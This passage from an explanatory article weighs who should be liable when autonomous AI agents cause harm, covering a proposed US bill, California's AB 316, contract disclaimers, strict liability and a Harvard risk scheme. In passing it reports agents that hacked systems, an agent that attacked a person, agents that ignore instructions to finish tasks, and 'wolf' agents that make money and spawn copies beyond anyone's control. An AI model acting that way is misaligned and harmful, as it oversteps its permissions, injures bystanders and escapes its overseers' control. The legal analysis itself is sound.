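Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make more use of this. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules:

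- **Operators** would come under the existing hacking law if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

The developer rule suits the Medicare case much better than a requirement of intent. A prosecutor would ask what OpenAI's tests had shown about its agents' hacking abilities before June, and what the company did about it. But under this rule, a developer could go to prison for something it merely had reason to know, a standard closer to negligence than the one for most serious crimes.

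The operator rule is less clear because that description applies "recklessly" to the agent, and an AI agent may not be capable of recklessness in the legal sense. Hawley's own account, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, makes more sense because he wants users to be liable when they deploy an agent recklessly. The bill was still a proposal in November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

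### "The AI did it"

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault.

In the class-booking case, California's AB 316 would stop Company Y from arguing that the agent decided on its own to hack Z, but the company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen this type of harm. These arguments are similar, so the law may change fewer outcomes than its supporters hope. It should at least rule out the argument Air Canada tried with its chatbot, and stop a company from comparing its agent to a burglar whose free choice relieves everyone else of responsibility. But victims would still have to prove their case. The nonprofit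 suing OpenAI, for example, would still have to address what the company knew.

Some companies are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In the Singapore example, Company Y's terms also make Alice responsible for whatever her agent does.

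Such terms generally bind only the people who agree to them. Z never had a contract with Y about the agent, so Y can't use its terms with Alice to defeat Z's claim. The terms matter more when the companies later decide who bears the cost. In the earlier example, the bank that repaid a customer's lost savings in full might have signed away its right to recover the developer's $30,000 share.

A bank controls what its agent can access, so it should bear some of the loss. But it can't retrain the model, and making the bank solely responsible ignores what the developer controls. Small businesses and consumers are worse off because they have little power to negotiate. IMDA warns that if every company in the chain can disclaim responsibility, the user will bear the burden. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act limits some disclaimers, though the group thought the subject needed further study.

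### Paying without fault

The group also considered strict liability, under which Z wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. One company, chosen because it can afford to pay or is closest to the victim, would compensate Z first, so victims would no longer have to sort out who did what. That company would then recover money from the others, partly according to how much control each had.

In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine. The courts made the reservoir's owner pay without proof of negligence, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. Some members of the group found this a useful comparison for agents that behave unexpectedly. Others didn't want to treat AI agents as dangerous things. The comparison fits an agent tested for its hacking ability much better than it fits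 a calendar assistant.

One objection is that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a technology executive goes further and suggests that companies would lose their incentive to test properly. That seems wrong, because a company that pays for every harm its agents cause can save money by causing fewer. The objection is stronger against insurance that charges every company the same premium, and perhaps against protecting users from all liability.

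A stronger objection is that one agent could cause losses far larger than its developer could pay or insure. The group therefore discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the damages, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent.

### What should liability depend on?

Mukherjee and Chang would keep liability based mainly on fault and make fault easier to trace, without making the AI system a legal person. They propose examining the system's goals, predictions and safeguards as stand-ins for intent, foresight and reasonable care, respectively. A court would then map how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another to trace fault back to human choices.

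A court might look at whether training rewarded Alice's agent for finishing tasks even when it ignored instructions. That would be good evidence against whoever chose the training. But it would show that the developer took a risk, not that they wanted the result, so courts should be careful about inferring anyone's intent from an agent's goals.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center begin their analysis of AI accountability with medieval English animal law. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

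| | Someone is accountable | No one clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | "Pomeranian": a city's business-advice chatbot | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have modified |
| **Higher risk** | "Pit bull": a system that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners of AI agents classed as Pomeranians or pit bulls would be liable for the harm their agents cause, and pit bulls would be regulated more closely. Society would mostly tolerate foxes. Regulators should keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests giving such systems digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions. A tag would have helped Scott Shambaugh find the owner of the agent that attacked him.

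Harvard Magazine offers the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned those agents and has acknowledged what they did, so they were more like escaped pit bulls. If losing control of an agent were enough to make it a wolf, companies would escape liability when they had been most careless.

When nobody can trace an agent to a human, Weinstock suggests treating it somewhat like a corporation and compensating victims from an industry-funded insurance pool or a government fund. Participants in the Washington discussion considered a similar idea based on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident.

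These rules and proposals base liability on quite different things:

| Rule or proposal | Who pays | What liability mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Control and foresight |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Usually the manufacturer | Role |
| Employer's liability, if courts extended it to AI | The deployer | Role, and benefit from the agent's work |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reckless operators and developers without reasonable safeguards | Control and knowledge |
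| "Solely responsible" terms | The customer | Bargaining power |
| Mukherjee and Chang's proposal | Those whose choices led to the harm | Control |
| Harvard scheme, agents with owners | The owner | Role |
| Harvard scheme, untraceable agents | An industry or government fund | Ability to pay |
| Strict liability with one company paying first | That company, then the others | Ability to pay or closeness to the victim, then control |

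Control is the fairest basis for punishment and for the final division of costs between companies. It's a poor basis for deciding whom the victim must sue first, because finding out who controlled what may take years. Role works better for that decision, since the victim can usually find out who made or ran the agent. A compensation fund makes sense when nobody can be found, but it can only compensate the victim, who may also want to know how the agent gained access.
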